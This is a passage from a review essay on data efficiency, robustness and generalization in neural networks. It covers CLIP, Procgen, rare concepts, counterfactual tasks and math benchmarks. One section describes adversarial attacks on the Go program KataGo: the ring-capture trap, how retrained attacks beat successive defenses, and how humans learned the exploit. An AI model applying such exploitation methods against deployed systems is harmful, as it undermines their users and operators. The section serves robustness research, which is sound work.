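Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Two classes of points scatter around two opposite centers, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Let z be the distance from a center to the boundary, measured in standard deviations of the scatter. Accuracy is then the share of a normal distribution that lies below z, so z = 0 means 50% and z = 1 means 84%. The shift multiplies the distance between the centers by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the centers in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly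 parallel to the boundary, so the move barely affects accuracy. This leaves:

z on shifted data ≈ (α/γ) × z on the original data

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that is 80% accurate on the original data is 72% accurate on the shifted data, and one that is 95% accurate on the original data drops to 87.5%. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so it affects accuracy on the shifted data only by changing accuracy on the original data.

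The formula fails if the shift is not random with respect to what the classifier learned, as when a shortcut stops working. For example, the score ranking of Zech and colleagues' five pneumonia detectors at the training hospitals was exactly reversed in Indiana. More generally, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features together can make accuracy on familiar data negatively correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar data.

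Miller and colleagues report other exceptions. They trained models to find tumors in tissue samples from some hospitals and tested them on samples from another. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% at the new one. Pretraining on other images changed the line relating the two accuracies for wildlife photographs, but not for satellite images. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) also finds that models with similar in-distribution accuracy can differ drastically out of distribution, although in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted images.

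In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's losses on different datasets and tasks are related. Pretraining data determined the relation, while model size, training settings and even the type of network generally made little difference. They conclude that developers should choose data for performance on later tasks and can choose the network for training efficiency. If that is right, a more efficient design reaches a given loss on one dataset with less training, but does not lower the loss on other datasets that goes with it.

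### Sample-efficient language models

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this most directly in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They made language models more sample-efficient in three ways and checked whether the models also became more robust. They plausibly would, because a model that learns a task from a few examples may never see the accidental clues in a larger dataset, and so can't learn to rely on them. In SNLI, a standard dataset of sentence pairs, one such clue is the word "cat", which happens to indicate that the two sentences contradict each other.

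They used 14 datasets for three tasks:

- **Inference.** The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Liu and colleagues trained models on SNLI or on MultiNLI, then tested them on the other dataset and on medical sentences.
- **Sentiment.** The model decides whether a movie review is positive. The reviews came from IMDb, Amazon and SST-2, a set of single sentences.
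- **Question answering.** The model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. Training used Wikipedia passages, and the tests included biomedical articles, newspaper stories and Reddit posts.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on samples of different sizes. They plotted in-distribution performance against the number of labeled examples, and out-of-distribution performance against in-distribution performance. Suppose model A needs 1,000 labeled reviews to reach 85% on familiar reviews and model B needs 300, so B is more sample-efficient. If B scores 81% on unfamiliar reviews when both models are at 85%, and A scores 78%, B is also more robust.

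| Change to the model | Effect on sample efficiency | Effect on average robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with prompts, which state the task in ordinary language | Better for inference and sentiment, but only with few examples | Better for both, again only with few examples |
| A larger pretrained model, in five sizes from 2 to 24 layers | Better for all three tasks | Better for sentiment, about the same for inference and question answering |
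| More pretraining text, from 10 million to 1 billion tokens | Better for all three tasks | Better for inference and sentiment, about the same for question answering |

The table covers eight combinations of a change and a task. Efficiency improved in all eight, and average robustness improved in five. The benefit of prompts disappeared after about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment.

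Results on some tests differed from the averages. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the single sentences of SST-2 and tested them on IMDb's long reviews, larger models were less robust, because their size helped on the single sentences but not on the longer texts. More pretraining text could improve robustness on biomedical questions even though it did not improve the average for question answering.

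Efficiency and robustness both improved in most combinations, but efficiency often improved alone. This suggests that the two are related but don't always have a common cause. However, Liu and colleagues count only the labeled examples used in fine-tuning. A model pretrained on a billion tokens needs fewer of these than one pretrained on 10 million, but it was pretrained on 100 times as much text. If it is more robust, that may be because the extra text covered more situations. Making the model larger while keeping the pretraining text the same is a cleaner test, and it improved average robustness on only one of three tasks.

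The best evidence for a link comes from fine-tuning with prompts. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) compares this method with conventional fine-tuning on the same pretrained model, using between 0.05% and 10% of a dataset. Models trained with prompts needed less data, and they were more robust to inputs designed to fool them than conventionally trained models with the same accuracy on normal text. However, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, warn that current tests with such inputs are easily thwarted and don't probe robustness deeply. Their study of more than 20 models also found that size alone does not make models adequately robust.

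The evidence is mixed even for models that use no labeled examples. If shortcuts in the labeled data were the main cause of poor robustness, these zero-shot models should be the most robust. Liu and colleagues found that zero-shot models were no more robust on average than prompt-tuned models with the same in-distribution performance. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) and found that zero-shot and in-context learning were more robust than full fine-tuning. The two results may differ because Liu and colleagues tested zero-shot models only on inference and sentiment. In many other comparisons, Awadalla and colleagues found that out-of-distribution performance depended only on in-distribution performance.

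### Children and networks

People seem to learn from little data and also to be robust, which is one reason the deficit view is attractive. But adults have seen so many images that their robustness might come from experience. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) tested this explanation with 146 children aged 4 to 15, nine adults and five networks. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, and the child pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a bear or a bicycle. In some pictures the researchers turned up to 35% of the pixels black or white, and in others they blurred and distorted the shapes.

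Children aged 4 to 6 did better on the distorted pictures than the two networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. They made more mistakes than adults overall, partly because they didn't yet know some of the objects well. They recognized only 36% of undistorted clocks, for instance, while adults recognized 97%. But distortion reduced the children's accuracy by nearly the same proportion as adults'. Networks trained on 14 million to 3.6 billion images were about as robust as people, and sometimes more so.

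Huber and colleagues estimated how many images children have seen from how long a child of each age had been awake and how often the eyes settle on a new point, about 2.6 times a second at ages 4 to 6. If every fixation counts as a new image, a child aged 13 to 15 has seen about 779 million. The network trained on 3.6 billion images went through them twice, 7.2 billion in total, and was about as robust as these teenagers, so it needed roughly ten times as many images. Successive fixations often show almost the same scene, so Huber and colleagues also tried lower counts. With one new image a second, the factor is about 30, and with one a minute it is well over 1,000.

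At small scale, the comparison supports the view that systems needing vast data generalize poorly. The ImageNet networks were 15% to 30% less robust than the youngest group of children, despite having seen about as much, if we count repeated images and use the two highest estimates for children. At large scale, the comparison supports the view that these systems are only expensive to train, because networks that needed far more images than people became as robust as people to these distortions. These networks learned inefficiently but were still robust, though a web-sized collection may contain many pictures with similar flaws, so the distortions may not have been unfamiliar to them.

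Networks that match people's accuracy can still recognize images differently. When an image's shape and texture suggested different objects, people of all ages chose the shape in 88% to 97% of cases, more often than even the networks trained on the largest collections. People also tended to make mistakes on the same noisy pictures as one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the match was 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks. The networks might therefore fail on other kinds of unfamiliar images that people handle easily.

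Huber and colleagues compare the two kinds of robustness to flight, which evolved separately in bats, birds and insects. A single difference between two kinds of learner can't establish a general link between data efficiency and robustness, because people and networks differ in many other ways. In an earlier version of the study, Huber and colleagues suggest that human efficiency may come from extra training data that children create by recombining memories in dreams and imagination, as well as from richer sensory input and evolved biases. If so, people would also need a lot of data but would make much of it themselves.

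People's robustness also depends on experience more than the study's main result might suggest. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites evidence that recognition under difficult conditions, such as clutter or unusual lighting, does not reach adult levels until at least age 10. Jang and Tong (2025) found in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* that people were already quite robust to noisy images but improved further after practicing on a few hundred. The improvement was specific to the categories they had practiced, so even efficient learners acquire some of their robustness one category at a time.

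### Proposed tests and frontier models

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose why efficiency and robustness should go together. A model that relies on a shortcut has to store a correction for every environment in which the shortcut fails, while a model with a stable rule stores only that rule. If the rule takes 100 units of storage and each correction takes 5, the rule takes less storage once there are more than 20 such environments. Learners under pressure to save storage should then end up with rules that hold everywhere.

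They predict that, among models for the same task, more efficient ones will lose less performance under a shift. They would count a correlation below 0.2 across at least 50 models as evidence against the link. This prediction is more precise than most claims in the debate, but it would not settle the question about data, because they define efficiency as improvement in performance per unit of model size, computation or energy, not per training example. One of their two formulas for efficiency also measures improvement under the shift, which would make some correlation likely by construction. Their suggested experiment compares standard training with training on deliberately varied data, so any gain in robustness could come from the data's better coverage.

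Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on frontier models. It would require several models that needed very different amounts of data to reach the same in-distribution score, and training even one is extremely expensive. Outsiders also rarely know what a frontier model trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unfamiliar to it.

A smaller version is feasible with existing methods. Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five networks learned as much from 200 million tokens as their standard method would from 750 million. Researchers could train a standard model on the larger amount, confirm that its loss matches the ensemble's, and test both on the same unfamiliar kinds of text. They would also need to compare the five-network ensemble with an ensemble of standard models, because averaging several networks might improve robustness whether or not it saves data.

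## Does adding data improve performance on unfamiliar cases, and where does it stop?

According to the ceiling claim, no amount of added data removes a network's weakness on unfamiliar cases. Researchers can test this by repeatedly adding training data and measuring performance on those cases each time. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar cases may close, it may narrow but take much more data for each further improvement, or it may close only for cases that resemble the new data, while the network still fails on others. Experiments with video games, photographs and the board game Go have produced all three results.

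### New levels of a familiar game

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. A program generates the levels, varying their layout, graphics and where enemies appear, so the supply of levels is virtually unlimited. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels outside the training set.

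Every agent played for 200 million time steps, however many levels it had, so the experiment changed the variety of the training data while keeping the amount of experience the same. An agent with 100 levels played 2 million steps per level, and one with 100,000 levels played 2,000.

With the smallest training sets, agents in almost every game did much better on the training levels than on new ones. Scores on new levels began to improve at around 500 training levels, but most games still had a large gap, and closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, although a larger set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the mix of levels acted as a curriculum. That could happen only if what an agent learned on one level helped it on others, so these agents were doing more than memorizing levels.

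In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order during training and went back to the first one whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels, but testing them in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the fixed order roughly mimics the usual way of training agents on Atari games. Some early failures of game-playing agents may therefore reflect how little their training varied.

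This is good evidence against a ceiling, but only for mildly unfamiliar cases, because the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, which later became one of the Procgen games. With enough levels and training time, agents learn to play all its levels almost perfectly. But the coin they have to collect is always at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go to the far right" fit every level equally well, so adding a million more levels would not give an agent a reason to learn one rather than the other. An agent that had learned to go right would fail if the coin were somewhere else.

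### Why CLIP was robust

In image recognition, the best-known improvement on unfamiliar cases came with CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021. It trained on 400 million images from the web and learned to match each one with its accompanying text. It can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a heron".

Most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs. CLIP loses only 6, while people do about equally well on both sets. CLIP also had much higher effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy achieve) on sketches, artworks and objects photographed from odd angles. Years of work on better training algorithms had not produced such gains.

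Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause of CLIP's robustness. Taori and colleagues had found that more data of the same kind leaves effective robustness unchanged, so size alone could not explain it. The text paired with CLIP's training images was a more plausible cause. To test this, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and neither came close to CLIP.

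They also trained a network on 15 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr without using the text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million of those images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a network trained with CLIP's method on the same 15 million images scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two networks therefore had similar effective robustness, even though the first had used text only to find labels.

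Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images were more diverse. For language models, *LLMs on the Line* also points to the training data. But Fang and colleagues compared whole collections of images and did not vary diversity alone. Varied photographs may have taught CLIP more general features, or the web images may have included sketches and artworks like those in the tests. Either would make CLIP more useful, but only general features would help with styles it had never seen.

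### Taking similar images out of the training data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP's scores came from training images that closely resembled the test images. They used LAION, a public collection of web images with text. About 3.1% of the drawings in a standard sketch test had a near-duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet.

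A CLIP model trained on about 200 million images scored 50.2% on a test set of sketches. A second model, trained without the 8.3 million images that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, scored 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. The close matches therefore accounted for only about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of advantage.

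However, this procedure could remove the sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch and still leave sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. By its lower estimate, renditions still made up 6.4% (about 12 million) of the images in an earlier collection from which close matches to six tests had already been removed, compared with 0.4% (about 5,000) of the images in ImageNet.

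Mayilvahanan and colleagues then used the classifier to select 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on these alone. This model did markedly worse on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to unfamiliar domains.

"Illusion" is too strong, because the researchers attribute a significant part, but not all, of CLIP's performance to familiar styles, and they found that training on one domain helps somewhat with the other. The 2023 result also needs an explanation. CLIP may have combined what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of other things, although the 2023 paper leaves this open. Such an ability would greatly reduce the data needed, because a model could recognize 1,000 kinds of object in 10 styles by learning 1,000 objects and 10 styles instead of 10,000 combinations.

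So the gap on renditions narrowed mainly because the training data came to include them. The deficit view predicts roughly this pattern, with large gains on the kinds of cases the new data cover and smaller gains on similar cases. More recent models have a similar problem with unusual content, such as the altered objects in *CounterCount*.

### The price of rare concepts

Even when the training data include something, a model may have too few examples to learn it well. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how performance depends on the number of examples. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", appeared in five training collections. They then tested 34 models, some of which classify or retrieve images while others generate them. Performance on a concept rose by about the same amount each time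 its frequency was multiplied by a constant factor:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples)

Suppose a model is 30% accurate on a concept with 100 example images and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase. It reaches 40% with 1,000 images and 50% with 10,000, but needs 10 million to reach 80%. Going from 70% to 80% takes 9 million more images, compared with 900 more to go from 30% to 40%.

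If this formula holds, enlarging the dataset does little to narrow the accuracy gap between common and rare concepts. Suppose the same model has 100,000 pictures of herons and 100 of wormsnakes, so it is 60% accurate on herons and 30% on wormsnakes. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, it reaches 70% and 40%. The gap is still 30 points, and it starts to shrink only when accuracy on herons can no longer rise much.

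Searching for a rare concept takes far fewer new images than collecting at random. A developer with 400 million images, 100 of which show wormsnakes, would need another 3.6 billion random images to get 900 more wormsnakes. Searching for wormsnakes would take only the 900, but the developer would have to know that they were missing. Collecting from another part of the web doesn't solve this problem, because the same concepts tend to be rare everywhere. Udandarao and colleagues compared the concept frequencies in four of the collections and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. In all of them, more than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collection.

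The formula comes from comparing different concepts, so models might do worse on rare ones partly because they are harder to recognize. A wormsnake, for example, looks much like other small snakes. To address other explanations, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from one collection, and separately used models trained on 30 million artificially generated images. The same pattern appeared both times. The artificial collection had a different mix of concepts from the web, so difficulty is less likely to explain the whole pattern. A direct test would be to add pictures of a chosen concept and retrain the model.

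They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by as much as 20 points. Among larger models, however, the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose, with each additional point on ImageNet going with about 1.58 points on the rare concepts. At that rate, a gap of 10 points would close after an improvement of about 17 points on ImageNet. Larger models may therefore learn more from the same few examples, in which case the amount of data needed to learn a rare concept is not fixed.

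These results fit the deficit view that the learner needs separate examples of everything. But they are weaker evidence about generalization than they may seem, because the task partly tests knowledge of names. Nobody can name a wormsnake without having come across the word, however well they generalize. The formula implies that performance keeps rising with frequency, without a ceiling, but that the last improvements require enormous amounts of data. This matters most for things that are rare on the web and that developers don't think to look for.

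### A hole in superhuman Go programs

Go is a hard case for the view that needing vast training data only makes an AI system expensive to train, because a Go program can generate unlimited data by playing against itself. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned this way. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

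Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to exploit KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, but human amateurs can beat the adversary. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. Far more search helped only a little, and the adversary still won 72% of games against KataGo with 10 million visits.

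The trick is simple enough for people to use. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way, and they later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two further defenses. The first was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The table gives results from both papers.

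| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defense | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original | 32 | 0% |
| Same | Original after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | Attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
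| Same | New attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same new attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer version | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates are not strictly comparable, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs searched to different depths. But they clearly show that training a program on an attack stops that attack, but a modified version then works. Tseng and colleagues' summary of the developers' defense reports that retraining the original attack raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defense.

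The new versions of the trap differ from the old ones in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. To people, these differences are subtle and don't make the trap harder to avoid. KataGo evidently did not learn a general rule about rings from the examples. The deficit view predicts this of a learner that picks up many narrow regularities. KataGo also failed in a different kind of position. Tseng and colleagues found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo with 512 visits.

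The ring attack also comes close to a test that would make the ceiling claim meaningful. Researchers had identified the type of position in advance, and three successive versions of KataGo, all trained on such positions, still lost to the attack. Because the transformer lost as well, Tseng and colleagues rule out the convolutional design as the cause. They suspect self-play, since a program that only plays copies of itself never meets an opponent that exploits a weakness they share. Such a gap in coverage could explain why KataGo had the weakness at first, but not why training on ring positions protected it so narrowly.

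Defenders of the cost view have two good replies. The first is that these tests are unusually harsh. The Procgen agents faced random new levels, while KataGo faced an opponent that had trained to find its mistakes and could keep practicing against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses. A program can fail such a test and still play almost every ordinary game well. But real attackers may search for weaknesses in the same way, so ordinary games are not always the right standard.

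Second, the defenses did help. After nine rounds, the separately trained attack won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had won 97.3% against the undefended program. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that with much more such training, attacks would take too much computation to find. Tseng and colleagues also think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so most of the computation went into producing the right data.

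The Go results show how inefficient it can be to remove a weakness one example at a time, though they don't prove that there is a ceiling. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo can't use such an explanation because it learns only from games.

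## Do language models recombine memorized patterns or learn general procedures?

Unlike KataGo, language models train on text that includes textbooks, worked solutions and explanations of methods. From these, a model could learn a procedure, a series of steps that gives the right answer for every input of some kind, such as adding two numbers column by column. It could also store many answers and fragments of solutions and combine the ones that resemble the problem. Either approach would produce good scores on familiar problems, but only a procedure would work reliably on unfamiliar ones. Skeptics' frequent claim that models merely interpolate is false in one common sense of "interpolate".

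### What interpolation means

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the geometric sense of interpolation, in which the new case must lie inside the convex hull of the training data. For the numbers 2, 5 and 9, the hull runs from 2 to 9. A photograph is a list of thousands of numbers, each a separate dimension. With so many dimensions, a new photograph is almost certain to be more extreme than the training data in some direction, which puts it outside the hull.

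They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about:

2^(d/2) ÷ d

With 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. With 3,072, the number in a small CIFAR-10 photograph, it is about 10^459. Real photographs don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured real data. They randomly chose some of the 512 features that a pretrained network computes for each ImageNet picture. With 10 features, 90% of test pictures lay inside the hull of a million training pictures. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did.

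In this sense, image classifiers extrapolate on nearly every test picture, including those they classify very well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) likewise points out that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test cases come from the same source as the training data. We therefore can't use the hull to separate the cases that networks handle from those they fail on. Closeness to the training data may still matter, since *Over-parameterization* (2022) says that test pictures lie outside the hull to a "significant yet limited" extent.

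A better claim for the skeptic is that a model's accuracy depends on how much of its training data resembles the problem. Researchers can test this without knowing how the network works inside, by comparing two problems that the same procedure solves in the same number of steps. A model that follows the procedure should do about equally well on both, while a model that relies on stored patterns should do better on the one that resembles more of its training data. A difference wouldn't prove that the model has no procedure, because its steps might be less reliable on unfamiliar material, just as people who know how to multiply make more mistakes with 17 than with 10.

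### Common numbers and probable answers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, ran such a test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Its training text is public, so they could count how often each number appeared. After two worked examples, the model had to multiply or add two numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. It got 35.9% of the multiplications right, but accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common 10% than when it was among the least common 10%. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training text.

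Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-J's accuracy also differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23, which are about equally hard. The gap nearly vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, which it did almost perfectly with eight examples. That task only requires putting a zero at the end of the number, and GPT-J probably learned this as a rule.

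In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, models would be more accurate when a task is common and when the right answer is probable text, even if the input fully determines the answer. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly when the shift was 13 but produced a fluent, unrelated sentence when it was 12.

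GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a probable sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable and 13% when they were improbable. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. A model would make such errors if it combined evidence from the input with a preference for probable text. Suppose the letters favor the right message over a rival by 20 to 1, but the rival is 100 times more probable as a sentence. The combined odds are then 5 to 1 in favor of the rival. This preference helps in transcribing a noisy recording, but it isn't needed for a cipher, which determines the message exactly.

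A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. On the cipher task, o1-preview was 92% accurate for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between the most and least probable messages was no smaller.

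The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared with o1-preview. For example, it was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with the second letters, although using the second letters took far more tokens. The difference returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Training for reasoning seems to have given it procedures that work on rare tasks but use more tokens there and fail sooner as the tasks get harder.

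### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of familiar tasks but kept the reasoning method the same. In base 9, for example, a column carries at 9 instead of 10, so 35 + 48 is 84 instead of 83. To check that the model understood each change, they also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five of the eleven tasks when prompted to reason step by step.

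| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules | Check of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | 98.2% | 38.6% in base 9 | 90.0% |
| Judge whether four opening chess moves are legal | 87.8% | 53.6% with knights and bishops swapped | 100% |
| Work out what a program does | 73.5% | 24.8% when lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 90.9% |
| Place objects by compass direction | 98.0% | 9.0% with all directions turned by 180° | 100% |
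| Judge whether a conclusion follows | 98.8% | 82.7% with premises that contradict common sense | 97.4% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 judged openings only slightly better than chance under the changed rules. On most tasks, though, models did better than chance after the rules changed, and models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the changed version. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models both reason and recite.

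GPT-4 did arithmetic more accurately in commonly used number bases than in rarer bases closer to 10. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers often use, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. However, without step-by-step reasoning, it got all 1,000 additions in base 10 right, so it showed no gap between common and rare numbers like the one Razeghi and colleagues had found in GPT-J.

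Putting 16 worked examples in the input closed much of the gap, raising GPT-4's accuracy to 99.9% in base 8 and 88.4% in base 9. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned addition from 16 examples, so it probably already had most of the procedure but did not apply it reliably in an unfamiliar base. The gains were leveling off, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would remove the gap in every base. They acknowledge that people might also do worse under changed rules if they had little time, but expect that people would manage if they had enough.

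Two newer tests suggest that related difficulties persist, though neither repeats this comparison. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested models on predicting what a program does after a change, and on a harder task that also required them to infer hidden facts from what the program originally did. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on the first task but got less than half of the second right. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reports that six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect at working out the consequences of open-ended "what if" questions. They did better on questions about science and technology, where stable mechanisms often determine the consequences. Both tests are harder than a familiar task with one rule changed, because the first requires extra inference and the second has open-ended answers.

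### Small changes to school mathematics

Changing the names and numbers in a math problem should not affect how well a model solves it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school math problems from a popular test into templates, then made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the original problems and 94.9% on the new versions. Scores fell from 96.0% to 92.7% for o1-preview, and from 87.0% to 79.1% for the smaller Gemma2-9b.

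The smaller drops may be due to chance. On 100 questions, the score of a model that is 96% accurate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a drop of 3.3 points is weak evidence of a real decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant if, as their critics assume, each answer is like a coin toss weighted by the model's overall accuracy. But they argue that a model that understood a problem would get every version of it right, so the variation between versions is itself a sign of fragility.

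Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the small ones and answered 185. With such clauses, accuracy was 63.1% for GPT-4o, 77.4% for o1-preview and 22.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model that had scored 88.0% on the original problems.

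Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, using every number is a shortcut that works on those problems, and training on more of the same kind would not remove it. Some of the added clauses are also ambiguous. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A person might reasonably subtract the donations.

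They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra relevant clause, which made it slightly better at such problems but worse at problems with two extra clauses. They conclude that scaling up training data will not help models reason. However, the 10,000 problems came from only 50 templates, so the experiment shows little about more varied data. The newest models they tested date from 2024. The best of them, o1-preview, scored 94.0% on problems with two extra relevant clauses, much higher than Phi-3.5.

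### How a network learned to add

Researchers can sometimes look inside a small network and find a procedure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. With numbers that wrap around at 113, the method works as follows:

1. The network places each number on a circle, so that each unit is a turn of 360/113 degrees, or about 3.2°. It does the same with several multiples of that angle.
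2. It adds the two angles, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A sum beyond 360° ends up back near the start of the circle, so the wrapping takes care of itself.
3. It gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer scores 1.
4. It adds the scores from the different multiples. With the basic angle alone, a wrong answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost a tie. With the basic angle and its 20th and 40th multiples, the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one about 0.83.

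Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and activity and disabled parts of it, which confirmed that it uses this method. At first, the network memorized the sums in its training set and did badly on others. It began to get new sums right only after much more training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

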